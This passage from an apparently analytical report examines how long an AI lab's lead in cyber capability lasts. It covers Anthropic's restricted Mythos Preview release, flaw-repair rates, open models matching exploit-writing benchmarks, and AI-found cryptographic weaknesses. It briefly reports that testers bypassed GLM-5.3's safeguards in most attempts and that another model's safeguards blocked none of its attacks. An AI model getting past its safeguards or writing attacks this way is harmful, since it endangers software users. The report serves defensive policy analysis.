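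The most useful experiment would give comparable researchers the same problems, with some using the laboratory's newest model and others using one six months older, which is about what a follower has. If both groups made similar progress, a follower would lose little by having the older model, and Abiri's view would look right. If the newest model made research much faster, and that advantage grew with each generation, the leader would have the kind of feedback in which λ₁ is positive.

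Such an experiment would have to count finished improvements in training rather than lines of code, because writing code may not be what slows researchers down. If they are held up by experiments that need scarce chips, a more capable AI researcher will mostly have to wait for chips too. The lead would then depend on who has more chips, as in the original lag formula. Gundlach and colleagues' results make this more plausible, since some of the best ideas may show their benefit only in large, expensive runs.

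Researchers could estimate θ by recording how long competitors took to match each improvement that AI systems discovered inside a leading laboratory. If competitors matched most of them within months, as they did with o1's method, faster discovery would mainly give followers more to copy.

If a follower can rent the leader's newest model and use it for its own research, research speeds up almost equally on both sides, which is close to the equal-speedup row of the table. If the leader keeps the model to itself, the follower has to rely on an older one. A growing delay between the end of training and public release would therefore be an early sign that a self-sustaining lead had become possible, although companies also delay releases for safety testing.

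Public measurements of the lag would show the change only slowly. In the example where the leader's research runs at twice the normal speed and the follower's at one and a half times, the lag grows by two months a year. Estimates made in the same month differ by more than two months, so outsiders would need several years of results from one consistent method that used tests without a ceiling and dated models by when they were trained, not released. The laboratories could run the experiment now with old and new models, but a company that found its lead was self-reinforcing would have commercial reasons not to publish the result.

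## Using a lead to repair software before others catch up

A temporary lead can still be long enough to repair a lot of software. While only one company has a model that can break into computer systems, it can lend the model to software maintainers so that they find flaws before an attacker with a similar model does. AISI describes this interval as time for defenders to prepare. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, is among those who argue that governments should expect dangerous capabilities to spread and should use the interval to adapt. The access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe supports this view, because a capability that keeps getting cheaper eventually reaches more people than any authority can police.

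Software suits this strategy because repairs last. Once defenders have fixed every flaw that a given model can find in a program, an attacker who later gets an equally good model will find none. A better model may find more, but the leader will usually have that model first too. The strategy works only if defenders search thoroughly and their fixes reach users before attackers get similar models.

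### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them without human help. Anthropic did not put the model on sale but gave access through Project Glasswing to about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also promised $100 million of free use, according to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and health care. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

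By late May the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 400 of them in its most important systems. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes this increase both to the new model and to much better techniques for directing such models and filtering their results.

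Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Far fewer flaws passed each stage after the scan.

| Open-source flaws by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
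| Fixed | 75 |

Maintainers had asked to receive some of the 530 reports unchecked. Many maintainers are volunteers, and the average repair time for a serious flaw was two weeks. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic expected many more fixes soon, because maintainers conventionally have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it.

Few fixes had followed by the autumn. The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings of all severities on 2 November, and that Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed, 15 more than eight weeks earlier. The true number of fixes is probably higher. VulnCheck itself traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The ledger also appears to omit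 flaws the partners found in their own products.

Still, repairs were very slow. In May, Anthropic estimated that its scans up to then would yield nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity. VulnCheck's 442 amount to 63 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need more than five years to fix all the estimated flaws, and at the ledger's rate more than ten. Companies that could fix their own code were much faster. Anthropic's business customers fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could buy.

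The number of flaws repaired during a lead is roughly the number fixed per month times the length of the lead in months. Doubling the repair rate therefore helps as much as doubling the lead, and is probably easier. For open-source software, funding maintainers could help more than keeping the model from rivals for another month.

Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from two to about 1,670. VulnCheck takes this as evidence of wasted effort, since other people often find and fix a flaw while Anthropic's report waits. But the rise also suggests that different searchers tend to find the same flaws. That is encouraging, because fixing the flaws Mythos Preview found protects people only if attackers would otherwise find some of them.

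### How long the defenders had

| Event in 2026 | Date | Days since the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic launches Project Glasswing | 7 April | 0 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 16 |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 with safeguards | 9 June | 63 |
| Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | 16 July | 100 |
| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 129 |
| GLM-5.3's weights are due | 28 August | 143 |

An OpenAI model came close to matching Mythos Preview within weeks, although Mythos Preview was still the strongest model on two tests of writing attacks in late May. OpenAI could ban customers who misused its model, so an equally capable model with open weights would be a greater threat to defenders.

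In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages. Models earn partial credit for progress towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best open model in June. But it never reached the final stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

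The institutes tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, and GLM-5.2 completed 11. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders and had a route deliberately built in for the attacker, so the result applies only to small, poorly defended companies. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of its attempts.

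Four weeks after Kimi K3's release, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared it with Mythos Preview for Anthropic. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports their ExploitBench results, in which GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. At GLM-5.3's success rate, Kimi K3 would be expected to succeed in about five of 41 attempts, although the two groups of testers may have used different settings.

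A developer can evidently close a gap in one skill much faster than its general progress would suggest. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. The first such open model took less than three months, though it came from only one company.

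By this measure, Glasswing's first partners had the capability for less than five months before anyone could download something similar. The organisations that joined on 2 June had 87 days. If one of them found and reported a flaw on its first day, the usual 90-day wait before public disclosure might not have ended when the weights were due for release.

Other tests suggest that defenders had longer. Epoch's cybersecurity index put GLM-5.3 level with closed models released six to seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 complex attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The US government's estimate of about four months is closer to Anthropic's. GLM-5.3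 may have matched Mythos Preview at writing attacks on browsers but been weaker at long operations inside a network.

Z.ai also gave defenders some time by holding back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. An open-source maintainer takes about that long to fix one serious flaw. The testing did not produce strong safeguards either. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts.

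On 27 August, the day before the weights were due, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In their open letter, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), they called this period "the defenders' window". After the release of a smaller version of GLM-5.3, the software developer jyn argued in *a year to fix security* that AI could find and fix flaws across the industry in the time left, but that getting the fixes to users would be hard.

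### When a fix gives away the flaw

A fix can help attackers if they see it before users receive it. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so each fix appears in the source code before the next version comes out. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, but anyone can study the changed code.

In October 2026 Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had the fixes. It did this for six successive releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, adds that the releases dated from 17 September to 26 October and that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours.

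All six attacks also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which the model found separately each time. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version of 27 October. Because the attacks shared this flaw, they are weaker evidence than six unrelated successes would be. The flaw also casts doubt on how thorough a search with the leader's model can be, because Mozilla had used Mythos Preview on Firefox in the spring and an open model still found a serious hole in the autumn. The earlier search may have missed the flaw, or Mozilla may have introduced it afterwards.

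Epoch's researchers could not produce a similar attack on Chrome, although they spent about $100,000 trying. A better model might succeed.

A longer lead would only have postponed this problem, because every new fix gives attackers another chance. Software makers can do more by delivering fixes sooner after they publish them. In Epoch's test, a fix that reached users within 12 hours would have been in time to stop all six attacks. Few organisations can update that quickly, since many first test that each new version does not break their other systems.

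### Who gets the head start, and who can check

Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. Only about 200 had Mythos Preview by June, or at most one in a thousand. Everyone who uses Firefox benefits when Mozilla repairs it, but some advantages stay with the organisations that have access. For example, the model helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. A security company with access can also improve its products while its competitors wait.

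Wider access would be fairer, but each additional partner gives criminals another possible way in. If each partner had a one in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of losing control of its access in a given month, the chance of at least one loss would be about 5 per cent a month with 50 partners and 18 per cent with 200. Anthropic can cut off a stolen account, so the danger is smaller than if partners held the weights. It would make sense to start with organisations whose repairs protect the most other people, and to include the maintainers of open-source projects even though they pay nothing.

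Foreign partners also cannot count on keeping their access. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access as a privilege that the country where a model is made can withdraw within days, as the United States did with Mythos 5 in June. A government that loses access partway through a lead may know about flaws in its software but lack the tools to finish repairing them.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Companies keep flaws private when the head start matters most, so nobody else can count them or judge how serious they are. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that AI companies need enormous investment and that warnings about dangerous models can serve as publicity. The claims about repairs are harder to check than those about Mythos Preview's abilities, which people outside Anthropic have tested. AISI found that the model was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks.

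VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as minor and had not yet assessed the other nine. The ledger's total therefore greatly overstates the number of confirmed flaws. The curl results do not disprove Anthropic's earlier finding that 91 per cent of the serious flaws its reviewers checked were real, because Anthropic has since begun leaving more of the checking to maintainers.

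VulnCheck also doubts that the flaws were very dangerous, since attackers have exploited only two of the 442 it traced. But that number could also be low because maintainers fixed the flaws in time. A better test would compare how often attackers break into software that Mythos Preview has scanned and into similar software that it has not.

### Weaknesses that a patch cannot fix

Some weaknesses are in the mathematics that a program relies on, so repairing them means replacing a method everywhere it is used. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks of this kind that Mythos Preview had helped to discover. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and one on a reduced version of AES, a very common encryption method. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk. Publication also let outsiders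 check the claims. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone could test the HAWK attack by running its code against a weaker version of the scheme.

In December Anthropic was far more secretive. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government but did not publish which methods are affected, how the attacks work or exactly when they found the weaknesses. They said the public was in no immediate danger. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods approved by the US standards agency NIST to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

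That gives them less than seven months, about as long as followers usually take to catch up. American and British authorities are aiming for the start of 2031 for the general switch, according to WPXI's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*, an Associated Press report. If other laboratories find the same weaknesses after the usual lag, most organisations will still be using the old methods. That lag is only a rough guide, because a particular mathematical discovery may come much sooner or later than a general improvement in models.

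Some encrypted data needs protection for much longer than the switch takes. The National Security Agency says foreign adversaries are already recording encrypted data in order to decrypt it later. If the weaknesses allow that, data stays secret for as long as necessary only if

years until the switch + years the data must stay secret < years until an adversary has the attack.

A hospital that switches to new encryption in two years and has to keep its records secret for 20 would need the old encryption to stay unbroken for 22 years. No AI lead measured so far is close to that long. Switching sooner puts less data at risk, but it cannot protect data that someone has already recorded. Digital signatures are easier to protect, because a forger usually has to act while people still accept the old method.

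The companies' secrecy prevents the public from checking their claims. The companies could have proved the claims by decrypting a message chosen by an outsider, but that would have revealed which encryption method was weak. Independent cryptographers could check the claims confidentially, but the public would then have to trust the cryptographers.

Even without details, rivals learn from the announcement that such weaknesses exist and that AI can find them. Followers reproduced the main results of AlphaFold 2 and o1 within months of learning that they were possible. Glasswing may have had a similar effect. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws after Anthropic had shown how well a model could do it, though Z.ai might have done so anyway. Two companies had already made such discoveries in cryptography separately, so a third might have made them without any hint.

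If the companies had said nothing, most organisations would have had less reason to hurry. The announcement also helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders only need to know which standards are safe, while attackers still have to discover a difficult piece of mathematics. This is possible because a safe replacement already existed. With an ordinary software flaw, someone has to write the fix first, and attackers can then study the fix to find the flaw.
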